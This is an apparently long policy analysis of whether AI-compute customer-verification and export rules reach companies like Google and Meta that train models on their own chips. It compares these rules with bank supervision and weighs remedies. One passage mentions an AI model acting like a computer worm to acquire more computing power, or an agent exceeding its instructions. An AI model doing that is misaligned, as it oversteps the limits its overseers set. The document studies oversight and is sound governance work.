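Colossus 2 is even harder to track, because SpaceX trains Grok there while leasing part of the site to Anthropic. SpaceX could report Anthropic's share in detail, and a regulator who knew the site's total capacity could subtract that share to estimate what was left for SpaceX. But the regulator would still not know whether SpaceX was using that capacity to train Grok 5, using it to run older models, or leaving it idle.

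## Do customer-verification rules reach a company that supplies itself?

Customer-verification rules mostly do not reach a company that supplies itself. American officials and legislators have drafted several rules that would require someone to check who is using large amounts of computing power. Nearly all of them assume that one party supplies the computers and another uses them, and most apply only when the user is foreign. Google training Gemini in its own data centers meets neither condition. The wording still matters because a company can sometimes bring a training run under a rule, or avoid the rule, by changing which subsidiary signs the contract for the computers.

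### The cloud rule that Commerce proposed in 2024

In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed the rule that comes closest to Egan and Heim's scheme. It would require American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those that trained certain large AI models. Donald Trump called for the identity checks in an executive order in January 2021, because foreign hackers were renting American servers, attacking from them and moving to new ones before investigators could catch up. Joe Biden's order of October 2023 added the reports on AI training. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the department's export controls, wrote the commentary published with the proposed rule. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) presents both requirements as protection against foreigners who misuse American computers.

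The customer-verification duty depends on four definitions in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024). A provider is any US person that offers an IaaS product. A product qualifies if it is "offered to a consumer" who can run software of their own choosing on it. A customer is anyone who contracts with a provider for an account, and an account is a "formal business relationship" with a record of transactions. Google's researchers fall outside the rule because Google neither offers them a product nor contracts with them for an account. Not being billed would not exempt them, since free trials count as products. The Bureau of Industry and Security confirms this reading when it describes a consumer who "contracts with a third party" for access to the hardware.

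i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, objected that the definition was far too broad because it could cover virtually any online service that lets users enter information. But the definition is broad only in the kinds of service it covers. A small hosting company would have to verify a Canadian who rented one server, while a company that ran 100,000 accelerators for its own researchers would have no customers to verify. Commerce estimated that the rule would affect about 25 direct providers, or up to 1,837 companies if every telecommunications reseller in the country also sold cloud services.

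The proposal also exempts Americans. A provider would collect a name, address, means of payment and contact details from every prospective customer to determine which were foreign. If a customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons, the rest of the rule, including the training reports, would not apply to the account. A beneficial owner is anyone who has at least a 25% stake, the same threshold as in banking, or substantial control. "US person" includes anyone located in the United States, so a French founder with a 30% stake would count as American while living in San Francisco but as foreign after moving to Paris. The foreign branches of an American company also count as American, but its foreign subsidiaries, which are separate companies under another country's law, do not.

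A provider would have 15 days to report a foreign customer's training run. The report would give the estimated number of operations, the start and finish dates, the type of accelerator and the customer's precautions against theft of the model. Commerce did not define which models would count, but said it would later publish technical conditions, possibly including a compute threshold. It gave four examples, all with an American supplier and a foreign beneficiary, and none in which a company trains a model for itself. In one, an American company invests in a foreign one and pays part of the investment in computing credits, a common arrangement between cloud companies and AI developers. The investor has to report if it has reason to believe that the credits will pay for a large model. In another, an American company trains a model for a foreign client on machines in someone else's building,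 and the company doing the training has to report, not the building's owner.

Commerce stopped taking comments on the proposed rule on 29 April 2024. Two years later, Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* (2024), an entry in a public tracker of technology rules, still listed Commerce as processing them, and there has been no sign since of a final version or a withdrawal. The AI reports now have a weaker legal basis than the identity checks, because in January 2025 Trump revoked the Biden order that instructed Commerce to require them. He left in place his own 2021 order, which calls for the identity checks.

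Biden's order had also told developers to report their largest training runs. Officials therefore expected American developers to report on themselves, and wanted cloud companies to report on foreign customers. On that view, the proposal didn't cover Google's own training because Google would report it as a developer, but this arrangement stopped working once the order was revoked.

### California's bill had no nationality test

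In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of very large AI models, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. Its main duties fell on developers, but it also gave some to operators of large computing clusters. An operator would have had to check any customer who used enough compute to train a model the bill covered, by recording the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose and assessing whether the customer intended to train such a model. The operator would also have had to keep the records for seven years and be able to shut down the customer's computing promptly. Because the bill's aim was public safety, these rules would have applied to American and foreign customers alike.

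The bill used both kinds of compute threshold. A model was covered if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at the market price of cloud computing. The example run meets both conditions, since its 216 million chip-hours would cost more than $100 million at any price above about 46 cents per chip-hour. A cluster was large enough if its theoretical maximum speed was at least 10^20 operations per second and its internal network was fast. The example's 100,000 chips, at 10^15 FLOP/s each, come to 10^20. Real H100s would fall about 1% short on 16-bit numbers and reach nearly twice the threshold on 8-bit ones. The bill referred to the maximum without naming a number format, so the 8-bit figure would probably have applied.

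Unlike Commerce's proposal, which identifies a provider by what it offers, California's bill identified an operator by the machines it ran. xAI would have qualified as soon as it switched on a large enough cluster, even if it rented none of it out. But the operator's duties began only when "a customer" used the compute. While xAI trained only its own models, it would have had no duties as an operator, and the state would have had to rely on the bill's separate duties on developers. Newsom objected mainly to the way the bill singled out models by their size and cost. The AI safety law that California adopted in 2025 contains no duties for cluster operators.

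### Export rules that follow the chips abroad

Export controls usually apply when chips are shipped. A company needs a licence to send advanced chips to China or to a Chinese company's data centre in a third country. A Chinese developer that supplies itself outside China is therefore covered, because it has to buy the chips first. Renting was not covered, because BIS advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Export controls therefore had a gap for companies that rent, whereas the gap that concerns Google and Meta is for companies that supply themselves. Most of the recent export-control rules and bills try to close the gap for renters.

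The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), issued in the Biden administration's last week, set up a worldwide system of chip licences. It also added a "red flag" to the department's list of warning signs that should make a company stop and ask questions. The new red flag was a request to a cloud company for help in training a model above 10^26 operations, if the customer or its ultimate parent was based outside the United States and 18 close allies. The provider was to ask whether the customer meant to export the finished model, and if so to apply for a licence or tell the customer to get one. The fear was that a model, unlike a rack of chips, could be sent abroad as a digital file.

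Two other passages dealt more directly with self-supply. Companies from the listed countries could receive chips there without a licence if they promised, among other things, not to rent them to companies from elsewhere for such training. They did not have to make a similar promise about training their own models. Exporters that notified the government of certain shipments of less powerful chips had to state whether the chips were going into a cluster. If so, they also had to state whether the cluster was "exclusively for internal use" by an American or allied company or would also serve outsiders through the cloud. So officials had considered companies that keep their computers to themselves, and seem to have worried less about them than about companies that rent computers out.

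In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. A year later, Congress's audit office decided in GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the announcement was itself a rule, which Commerce had to submit to Congress, and that the Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect until Commerce formally rescinded it. Commerce did so on 19 November 2026. For the eighteen months in between, the warning sign for cloud companies stayed in the regulations, although the administration had said publicly that it would not enforce it.

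**The chip-export rule of January 2026.** Since 15 January the government has been willing to consider sales of the Nvidia H200 and similar chips to China case by case. The conditions, published in the Federal Register (2026), include a form of KYC. The exporter has to ask the Chinese buyer how it will keep military users and other prohibited parties from using the chips remotely, and pass the answer to BIS. The exporter also has to list any intended cloud customers from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must verify further conditions, for example that the buyer won't give models trained on the chips to anyone not named in the licence application.

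Suppose a Chinese developer buys 100,000 H200s to train its own model. It has no cloud customers to list, so the extra conditions for cloud businesses do not apply. The exporter still has to confirm that the buyer is not a military user and describe the building's physical security. Of the rules here, this export rule is the only one in force that would reliably bring a self-supplying developer to the government's attention. It does so because the developer is buying chips, regardless of what it trains on them.

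**The remote-access rule of November 2026.** The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which rescinded the Diffusion Rule, also covers rented compute. A company now needs a licence to send advanced chips to an overseas data centre if it knows that the data centre will supply a significant amount of compute to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Chip exporters and data centres must investigate their customers, including any indirect Chinese ownership. The Bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the purpose is to stop companies getting round the chip controls through "data centers in third countries".

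Wiley Rein gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each value it processes. A chip from the example run scores 1,000 × 16 = 16,000, so 750 of them reach the threshold. This is far lower than the thresholds in the other rules, since 750 chips at 40% utilisation would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. The cluster for the example run is 133 times the threshold.

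**Bills in Congress.** The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) would go further and let Commerce regulate remote access to controlled chips anywhere, including in the United States. The bill doesn't require any checks; Commerce would have to decide who must verify whom. The House passed it on 12 January 2026, but the Senate must also pass it. The bill had evidently not resolved the issue by 26 June, when two House members introduced a Cloud Security Act and still described cloud access as a major loophole in export controls. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) reports that their bill would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to Commerce. Neither bill gives a company any reason to report its own training.

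### The example run in six arrangements

The table shows how the four texts that deal most directly with the use of compute would treat the example run. The results depend on three assumptions: that the American company's computers are in the United States, that California's bill became law and applied to them, and that Commerce's unpublished technical conditions would have covered a model of this size. "None" means that nobody has to check or report the developer. Of the four, only the November 2026 rule is in force.

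| Who trains the model | 2024 proposal | SB 1047 | Diffusion Rule's warning sign | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese company, renting | Verify and report | Verify | Ask about export | None; licence if the data centre is abroad |
| US start-up, renting | Confirm that it is American | Verify | None | None |
| Cloud company's own laboratory | None | None | None | None |
| Cloud company's London subsidiary, on the parent's computers | Verify and report, if it has an account | Verify, if it counts as a customer | None | None |
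| US owner with no customers | None | None | None | None |
| US joint venture, half-owned by a listed Japanese company, renting from its American partner | Probably only basic details | Verify | None | None |

The Chinese company's last cell is the most awkward for the government. The November rule targets circumvention through shipments to data centres abroad, so it doesn't apply to chips that stay in Virginia. The 2024 proposal would have covered them, but Commerce never finalized it. Sanctions and the rules on military users still apply, but no general federal rule requires an American cloud company to verify a Chinese developer that rents 100,000 accelerators inside the United States. This gap in the rules for ordinary rented compute is larger than any gap peculiar to Google or Meta.

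The 2024 proposal would have revealed little about domestic training even when there is a provider, as the example of the American start-up shows. If a founder in Paris held a 25% stake in the start-up, however, the provider would have to verify the account and report the training run. The proposal would also have revealed little about the arrangement in which CoreWeave supplies OpenAI through Google. CoreWeave would establish that Google was American, Google would do the same for OpenAI, and no report would follow unless one of them had a foreign beneficial owner.

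The London subsidiary is the only case in which the 2024 proposal applies within a cloud company's own corporate group. A company organised under British law is a foreign person even if Americans own all of it, and the proposal has no general exception for affiliates. If the subsidiary has an account with its parent, the parent must therefore verify it. Verification would be a formality, but from the training report Commerce would learn the size of the run, its dates and the type of chip. It would learn none of this if a California division of the parent did the same work. The case is realistic because Google's main AI laboratory grew out of DeepMind, a British company that Google bought in 2014.

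It is harder to say whether such a subsidiary has an "account". Tax authorities generally expect companies in one group to charge each other for services as unrelated companies would, so there may well be a contract and a record of payments. But the parent could run the job in its own name and treat the London staff as contractors who help with it. If the subsidiary owned a cluster in London, the proposal would not apply, because the Bureau of Industry and Security says that a foreign subsidiary of an American provider is not itself a "U.S. IaaS provider".

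Moving the subsidiary to Singapore changes the result again. Singapore was not on the Diffusion Rule's list of close allies, and the warning sign covered customers based outside the listed countries even if their parent was American. The November rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) notes an exclusion for recipients with an American parent, provided the exporter files reports. An American hyperscaler can therefore supply its own Singapore subsidiary without a licence. The government would know that the chips had gone there, but not what anyone was training on them.

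The rule doesn't reach the joint venture because a beneficial owner has to be an individual. The rule counts a joint venture as an entity, and this one would be a foreign customer if the partners had organised it in Tokyo instead of Delaware. The Japanese partner's shares belong to thousands of people, none of whom is likely to hold 25% of the venture. The provider would have to look for a person abroad who exercises "substantial control", and Commerce asked for comments on what that phrase should mean. If the partner were Chinese, the November rule would require a closer look at indirect ownership, though again only for a data centre abroad. If the venture bought its own cluster, it would have no customers, like the owner in the fifth row.

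### Foreign threats and missing customers

Self-supplied training falls outside these rules for two reasons. Commerce's 2024 proposal exempts Americans because its purpose is to counter foreign threats, and the rules require companies to verify only their customers. If Commerce deleted the exemption, cloud companies would have to verify the start-up and the joint venture but still not their own laboratories, and Meta would still have nobody to verify when it trained on its own clusters. California's bill is close to a test of this because it had no such exemption. As the table shows, it covered the start-up and the joint venture but left out the laboratory and the owner, because neither is a customer.

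If Commerce only rewrote its definitions so that a company supplying computers to itself counted as both provider and customer, Google's and Meta's Californian researchers would still be exempt as Americans. The federal proposal would reach them only if Commerce also ended the exemption for Americans. The new definitions would be simple to draft, but ending the exemption would turn a measure against foreign hackers and spies into general oversight of American AI companies. Trump's 2021 order calls for identity checks on foreign persons, so Commerce would probably need a new order, and perhaps a new law, to end the exemption.

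The definition of a provider can defeat the rule's purpose. Suppose a Chinese-owned company builds a cluster of 100,000 accelerators in Texas and performs the example run there. In 2024 Commerce was worried about this kind of case, in which a foreign-controlled developer uses American infrastructure to train a very large model. But the company rents from nobody, so no provider has to verify it or report the run, and the owner of the land or the building would not become a provider by housing the machines. The November rule doesn't help either, because the chips have not gone to a data centre abroad. The government might block the project through its review of foreign investments or persuade the chip manufacturer not to sell, but neither step would involve the customer-verification rules.

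The Remote Access Security Act avoids this problem, at least partly, because its central definition mentions neither a customer nor a provider. It covers a foreign person who uses a controlled item over a network "from a location other than where the item is physically located", if Commerce finds that the use could pose a serious risk. Engineers in Beijing who ran the Texas cluster over the internet would fit the definition. So might the staff of an American company's London subsidiary when they log in to the parent's computers, with or without an account. But the bill would not give Commerce power over the same run if American engineers did it in Texas, or over Gemini's training when Google's staff in California do it on computers in the United States.

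## What can verification mean when provider and developer are the same firm?

A firm that trains a model on its own computers can still protect the model, keep records of the run and measure how much compute it used, in some ways better than a cloud company can for a customer. But nobody learns anything new from an identity check, no second company can contradict the firm's account of the run, and the firm would have to enforce any cutoff against itself. To replace the second company, a regulator would need its own inspectors, informants among the staff, or real separation within the firm.

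### The four roles without a customer

Heim and colleagues assign four roles to providers, and securing the model is the one that changes least when the provider is also the developer. In a rented data centre, the customer decides who can log in and trains its own staff, so a careless customer can undo the provider's work. A self-supplying firm handles both the provider's and the customer's share of security, and it owns the model that a thief would want. Its interest isn't quite the same as the public's, because if someone stole the model and used it for cyberattacks, the firm would lose a valuable product but bear little of the wider damage. Heim and colleagues suggest that governments could make security measures compulsory, as they already do for data centres that hold medical or military data. Such a requirement could apply to a self-supplying firm even if it has no outside customers.

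A firm that supplies its own computing also keeps records of its use, although there is no invoice. Any company with a large cluster has to know which machines are working on which job so that it can repair faults and share chips between teams. Heim and colleagues describe two ways to turn such data into a compute total. The theoretical method applies the usual formula with an assumed utilisation. The empirical method uses measurements, such as counters on each chip that record the instructions it has executed, the flow of data to and from its memory, or the power it draws. A cloud company would need carefully drafted terms of service to collect this much detail about a customer. A self-supplying firm can collect it freely, and can also inspect the code and training data, which a cloud company normally can't.

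A regulator has to decide whether to believe the firm's records. For the example run, they would show 100,000 chips at work for 90 days, which at full speed would come to 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP. At 40% utilisation the real total is 3.1 × 10^26, but a firm that claimed 12% could report 9.3 × 10^25, just below a threshold of 10^26. Utilisation that far below the usual range would look suspicious. The firm could also describe the run as several smaller ones. Heim and colleagues want providers to check this kind of claim by comparing what a customer says it trained with how it used the chips. A separate cloud company could do this with its own power meters and network traffic, but here the developer owns the meters.

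A provider's records are also useful after an accident because they are a second copy. Heim and colleagues point out that a developer that broke the law may not have kept adequate records of its own. When the provider is also the developer, the firm that investigators might hold responsible has the only copy.

Verification loses the most when the provider and developer are the same firm. Its first step, establishing who the customer is, becomes a formality because the identity of a firm like Google is already known. Identity checks still have one use inside a large firm. Egan and Heim mention in a footnote that an AI model might behave like a computer worm and try to obtain more computing power, and they want providers to make sure that whoever uses the compute is a legitimate legal entity. The equivalent inside a firm would be a rule that a named employee must answer for every large job.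 It might catch an intruder, a careless engineer or an AI agent that had exceeded its instructions, but it wouldn't catch anything that management had approved.

The next step, comparing the developer's claims with the provider's evidence, requires two parties. Heim and colleagues liken it to a selective tax audit. By the same analogy, a firm that is both provider and developer is like a self-employed person. A tax office can check an employee's return against the wages the employer reported, but for a self-employed person it often has only the return.

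A self-supplying firm is technically better able to enforce rules than a cloud company, but it has less reason to. It can easily block a single model and leave everything else running, which a cloud company can't, but the model it blocks would be its own product. A cloud company that suspends a customer loses some revenue, whereas Google would fall behind OpenAI and Anthropic if it suspended the training of Gemini. The order to stop would therefore have to come from outside the firm, and Heim and colleagues noted in 2024 that the US government would need new legal authority before it could use providers to halt training runs. With a self-supplying firm, such an order would simply be an order to the developer, and calling the firm a "provider" would add nothing.

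### What the founding papers say about in-house compute

Both papers that set out provider screening in detail anticipated the problem. In a box defining "compute provider", Egan and Heim favoured a definition broad enough to include in-house compute above the threshold. Large technology companies might then monitor their own use and keep records in line with the scheme. Egan and Heim called for more research on this and didn't say who would check the records. They thought the government might be able to base a scheme for cloud companies on Trump's 2021 order, but that the president would probably have to issue a new one to cover in-house use.

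Five months later, Heim and colleagues took a firmer position, writing that a large technology company must not be able to avoid the duties by labelling its use "internal provisions". They chose "compute provider" over "cloud provider" partly to include companies such as Meta that mostly supply themselves. If legislators adopted this position, Google would be legally required to verify itself as a customer, which would help only if someone else checked the result.

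In discussing how to regulate cloud providers, Heim and colleagues warn that a provider and developer that are the same firm or close partners have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting", because both profit from rapid progress. Their example of a single firm is Google, and their examples of partners are Microsoft with OpenAI and Amazon with Anthropic. It seems a mistake to treat the two cases alike, because partners have to agree on a false report and either might reveal it if they later fell out, while a manager in a single firm can order one. However, a single firm can't blame a partner if the report turns out to be false.

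Heim and colleagues propose more outside scrutiny and reporting, a scheme for whistleblowers and, in the longer term, rules that keep providers sufficiently independent of their customers. They call these longer-term rules "prudential", a term from banking for rules about the soundness of an institution itself. A government could enforce the rules through operating licences or access to advanced chips, and could use antitrust law to limit the partnerships with the strongest incentives to mislead.

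### How regulators treat a bank that acts for itself

Banks also lend to companies in their own group and trade with their own money. American regulators don't handle either activity by asking the bank to verify itself.

The US customer identification rule, which the Treasury and the bank regulators issued in 2003, requires a bank to identify customers who open accounts. It defines an account as a "formal banking relationship", much as Commerce's 2024 proposal for cloud companies refers to a "formal business relationship". But the bank rule's definition of a customer excludes banks and other financial institutions that have a government regulator. It also excludes government bodies and, for their domestic business, companies listed on the main American stock exchanges. If one regulated American bank opens an account at another, the second bank doesn't have to apply the identification procedure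 to the first, though it still has to watch for suspicious transactions.

These exclusions would have odd results in cloud computing. Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Amazon and Meta all trade on Nasdaq, so if Commerce copied the banking definition word for word, Nebius wouldn't have to identify Microsoft, and CoreWeave wouldn't have to identify Meta. That might be sensible, because neither customer's identity is in doubt. But bank regulators can exempt a bank because another official already examines it, and no federal agency examines AI developers in the same way.

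The main rules for dealings within a group are sections 23A and 23B of the Federal Reserve Act. A bank's loans to any one affiliate, together with certain other transactions, generally can't exceed 10% of the bank's capital and surplus, or 20% for all affiliates combined. The bank must usually obtain collateral for the loans, and the terms must be at least as good for the bank as those it would get from an unrelated company. Regulators assume that a bank knows its own affiliates, but worry that it will treat them too generously, at the expense of depositors and the deposit insurance fund.

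A bank's own trading falls under separate rules. The Volcker rule, part of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, prohibits most short-term trading for a bank's own profit, with exceptions for activities such as hedging. Capital rules require a bank to fund riskier positions with more of its shareholders' money. The law also generally requires a full on-site examination every 12 months, or every 18 months for smaller banks in good condition. At the largest banks, some examiners work on the premises all year.

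Banks do have to report on themselves in one respect. If a bank suspects one of its own employees or directors of a crime involving the bank, it must tell the government, whatever the amount. If the suspect is a director or senior executive, the bank must inform the other directors but may not tell the suspect. Banks must also arrange independent tests of their anti-money-laundering controls. But examiners oversee all of this and can ask to see the files.

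If cloud companies are compared to banks, one that trains its own model is like a bank that trades with its own money. Regulating it in the same way would mean limiting what it may do and having examiners check that it complies. This would amount to placing a duty on the company as a developer and giving examiners strong powers to inspect it.

Bank examiners have better evidence than examiners of a company's own training runs would have. Nearly every trade has another party, such as a buyer, an exchange or a clearing house, whose records can confirm or correct the bank's books. A training run on a company's own chips has no other party, and the firms that sold the company chips and electricity know at most that it had the means to do the run. Bank examiners also have an easier quantity to work with, because they can add up a bank's loans in dollars and compare the total with its capital.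 A total in FLOP varies with the number format and the assumed utilisation, and is a poor measure of how dangerous the model is.

The two kinds of banking rules also have different purposes. Banks check customers to keep criminals' money out of the financial system, while supervisors watch banks' trading mainly because a bank might fail. It makes sense to have different rules for these different risks. In AI, a dangerous model is equally dangerous whether its developer rented or owned the chips, so it's harder to justify checking developers that rent chips more closely than those that own them.

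### The remedies applied to a fully integrated firm

Google is the hardest test for the remedies, because it designs chips, owns data centres, trains models on them and sells the results.

For outside scrutiny, Heim and colleagues suggest spot checks on providers, investigations when something looks wrong, and a registry of sales and transfers of advanced chips. They also describe a part of Biden's 2023 order that applied to cluster owners whether or not they had customers. A company with a cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, and with a fast enough internal network, had to report the cluster, its location and its computing power. Trump ended that duty when he revoked the order. Even if the duty had remained in force, the reports would have shown only what a company could train, and a firm like Google could complete the example run on a small part of its declared capacity.

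An inspector with the right to enter the building and read the logs would learn much more. The logs would still be the firm's own, so much depends on whether the inspector could measure anything independently. Egan and Heim warn that any new regulator would know far less than the companies it supervised, and could come to depend on them. They recommend that the regulator seek help from independent AI researchers and from governments with more experience of regulating AI. Outside scrutiny replaces the missing second party more directly than any other remedy, but it also needs the most expertise inside government.

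**Whistleblowers.** A firm would struggle to hide a run on 100,000 chips from its own staff, so rewards for informants suit an integrated firm better than most remedies do. Egan and Heim propose financial rewards and point to a December 2022 law that increased payments for tips about money laundering. Under that law, an informant can receive 10% to 30% of the penalties the government collects, if those penalties exceed $1 million. Such rewards work only if the penalties are large. Thirty per cent of the $500,000 fine that changed American banks' behaviour in 1985 would be $150,000, less than many AI researchers earn in a year.

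Whistleblowing also depends on there being a rule for the company to break. If no law requires a company to report its training, an employee who reveals an unreported run may only have leaked a trade secret. An integrated firm also has fewer potential witnesses who are independent of the developer. When Anthropic rents from Amazon, engineers at Amazon might notice something wrong and could report it without risking a career at Anthropic.

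In 2023, Microsoft proposed licences for developers of the most capable models and for data centres. To obtain a licence, a data centre operator would have to meet standards for cybersecurity, physical security and safety design, and possibly comply with export controls. Microsoft also proposed reversing the banking principle of "know your customer" by requiring developers to "know the cloud", meaning that they could use only licensed data centres. The proposal expressly allowed a developer to build and run its own cloud if it met the same standards.

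Licensing therefore works for Google or Meta, because the licence goes to whoever runs the data centre. It gives the regulator conditions to enforce and a reason to visit. But some of Microsoft's proposal would mean little in a firm that is both operator and developer. Microsoft wanted operators to help regulators confirm that developers had their own licences, and an integrated firm would be confirming its own. Microsoft also wanted operators to be able to intervene in AI systems that control critical infrastructure, such as electricity grids, as a "second and separate layer of protection". Google would still have a second layer, but it would be separate only technically, because the same company would run both.

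Punishment would be awkward too. If a regulator withdrew the licence of a data centre that trained Gemini and also served hospitals and banks, those customers would suffer for something they hadn't done. Separate licences for individual clusters would reduce the problem. Microsoft, which already had the security staff and the data centres, would also have found a licence easier to obtain than a small competitor would. No American law has adopted the proposal. For an integrated firm, its most useful part is probably the licence for developers, which would require advance notice of large training runs, risk assessments and testing by outside experts, regardless of who owns the chips.

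Rules to keep cloud providers independent of their customers are easiest to imagine when the two are partner firms, because regulators could limit investments or exclusive contracts between them. In an integrated firm, the rules would first have to create two separate parties. In a mild version, Google would put its TPU clusters into a subsidiary with its own managers, accounts and compliance staff, and Google DeepMind would sign a contract with it for each large run. This would give the subsidiary a customer and probably improve the records. But the parent would still appoint the managers and set the budgets on both sides, so the subsidiary would be defying its owner if it delayed a Gemini run over a missing document.

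In a strict version, Google would have to sell the clusters, and Google DeepMind would become a tenant like Anthropic. That would be very expensive for a company that designs its chips, data centres and models to work together. The new owner might not be independent either, because if it earned most of its money from Google, it would have as much reason to avoid trouble with its tenant as SpaceX has with Anthropic. A sale seems out of proportion as a way to check a training run when inspectors could do much of the same work, though there may be good competition arguments for breaking up large technology companies.

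### When the provider screens a rival

Integration also gives a provider reason to be stricter with competitors that rent its computers than with its own laboratory. Google, for example, trains Gemini and rents TPUs to Anthropic. Under a rule that covered only customers, Anthropic would have to explain its largest training runs to Google, while Google would not have to explain Gemini's to anyone.

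The best evidence of what cloud providers can learn about the AI developers they host is *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff study from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). It draws on internal documents and written answers that the FTC ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic to supply, with evidence running to September 2024. The study covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and the separate partnerships Amazon and Google each had with Anthropic. In all three, the cloud provider had invested in the developer, and the developer had agreed to spend much of the money on that provider's cloud. The public version mostly conceals which company did what.

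The documents show that developers passed a great deal of information to their hosts. One host described its partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball" for predicting what infrastructure AI would need. Another saw its partnership as a stopgap until its own model was competitive. At least one had access to its partner's model outputs and planned to train its own models on them. Some partners placed engineers in each other's teams, and one company called these engineers "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. One host also received weekly revenue trends. According to one host, its partner continued to feel a "competitive threat" from it.

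Much of this information came from rights that the hosts had negotiated as investors, so a company that only rents out chips probably learns less. But the FTC staff add that a host can gather usage data just by running its service. All three hosts also offer other developers' models alongside their own and can see how much customers use each one. The staff didn't judge whether anyone had broken the law. The *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, which Commissioner Melissa Holyoak joined, accepts the staff's report only in part.

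A screening duty would add to what the host knows, because under Egan and Heim's scheme the host would also have to ask about the customer's purpose and enquire further if the pattern of use changed. If Anthropic rented the chips for the example run from Google, Google would know that they were being used for frontier training and not to serve subscribers. Google could reasonably guess from the start date and the number of chips when Anthropic would have a new model to release.

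The information-sharing that Egan and Heim want between providers would make this worse. Amazon and Google, which both train competing models, could end up telling each other about Anthropic's plans. Egan and Heim suggest a cryptographic technique called private set intersection, which lets two companies find the names on both their lists without revealing the others. This would help uncover a customer that wanted to stay hidden. It would do little to protect Anthropic, whose use of both clouds is public, because the sensitive information is how much it uses and when.

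The host could also use its enforcement power against rivals. The FTC staff raised the possibility that a host might limit computing power for developers other than its own partner. A legal duty to investigate suspicious runs would give the host a plausible excuse to delay a rival. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. That would keep most commercial data away from the government, but it would let a competitor decide what is suspicious. Where the provider competes with its customer, a fixed report looks like the better choice. It would contain the same few numbers for every run above the threshold, giving the government more data and the host less discretion. Compliance staff who had no contact with the host's own AI laboratory could send the report directly to the regulator.

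Competition authorities have so far concentrated on the cloud market as a whole. In July 2025 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) concluded its *Cloud services market investigation* by recommending that priority be given to investigating whether Microsoft and Amazon should face special rules in cloud services. In March 2026 it decided not to open that investigation for now, according to the law firm Macfarlanes' *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions*. Tech Policy Press' *UK cloud regulator opts for voluntary commitments, launches Microsoft investigation* reports that it instead accepted non-binding commitments from the two companies. These cover the fees for moving data out of a cloud and the ability of different clouds to work together. They may make it easier for a developer to leave a host it distrusts, but they don't restrict what the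 host does with information it already has.

The European Commission may go further. On 25 June 2026 it reached the preliminary view that Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should count as "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest online platforms (EUbusiness' *Microsoft, Amazon Cloud face new scrutiny under EU internet rules*, 2026). One of its reasons was that the companies' AI tools and partnerships had become decisive when businesses chose a cloud (TMTPost's *欧盟委员会初步认定AWS及Azure应被列为《数字市场法》守门人，亚马逊、微软面临更严格审查*). If the Commission confirms its view, the companies will have six months to comply.

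The Act prohibits a gatekeeper from using its business customers' non-public data to compete with them. Provider screening would need a similar safeguard, though the Act's protection is less clear for a training run in Indiana than for a service for customers in Europe. The preliminary finding also leaves out Google's cloud, although Google has the strongest in-house models of the three.

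## Who decides inside a hyperscaler that a large training run may go ahead?

Senior executives almost certainly decide whether the largest training runs go ahead, because these runs use computing power that the company could otherwise sell or use in its own products. Safety staff have most of their influence after that decision. Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and xAI have all published frameworks for managing severe risks from their models, but none of the frameworks clearly requires anyone to approve a training run on safety grounds before it starts.

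### How a run gets its chips

A training run on 100,000 chips depends on decisions the company made long before anyone designed the model. It had to forecast its needs, find a site with enough electricity, order the chips and build a data centre. Construction alone can take two years.

Meta has been unusually open about who does this planning. In January 2026 Mark Zuckerberg announced an organisation called Meta Compute and plans to build tens of gigawatts of capacity this decade, "and hundreds of gigawatts or more over time", according to Axios' *Meta launches new "Meta Compute" initiative to build AI infrastructure* (2026). That is many times the capacity OpenAI was renting at the end of 2025. Meta Compute is led by Santosh Janardhan, who runs the data centres and oversees the software and Meta's own chips, and Daniel Gross, who handles long-term capacity planning and deals with suppliers,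 according to eWeek's *Meta Compute Initiative Launches for AI Infrastructure Boost*. Both report directly to Zuckerberg, according to Mann's *How Meta Is Reshaping Its Organization for an AI Computing Blitz*.

The company then divides its capacity among cloud customers, its own products and research. Contracts limit how quickly it can change the split. Once Google has promised TPUs to Anthropic, it can't simply take them back when the Gemini team wants a bigger run. A company can also get more chips without taking them from cloud customers by renting from someone else, as Microsoft does from Nebius.

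The price of rented chips shows why top executives get involved in dividing up the company's chips. At the rate Google agreed to pay SpaceX, 100,000 GPUs would cost about $2.5 billion for 90 days, although those GPUs are probably faster than the chips in the example run. A cloud company that trains on its own chips avoids this rent but gives up the chance to charge a customer a similar amount.

Within the laboratory's share, each team on a large shared cluster usually gets a quota of computing power. A program called a scheduler assigns jobs to machines, starting each job when its team has enough quota and suitable chips are free. It may interrupt less important work to make room. This suits thousands of small experiments, but a run on 100,000 chips would probably never start that way, because so many chips with fast connections between them are never idle at the same time. Somebody has to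 reserve a block of machines for months and move other teams off it.

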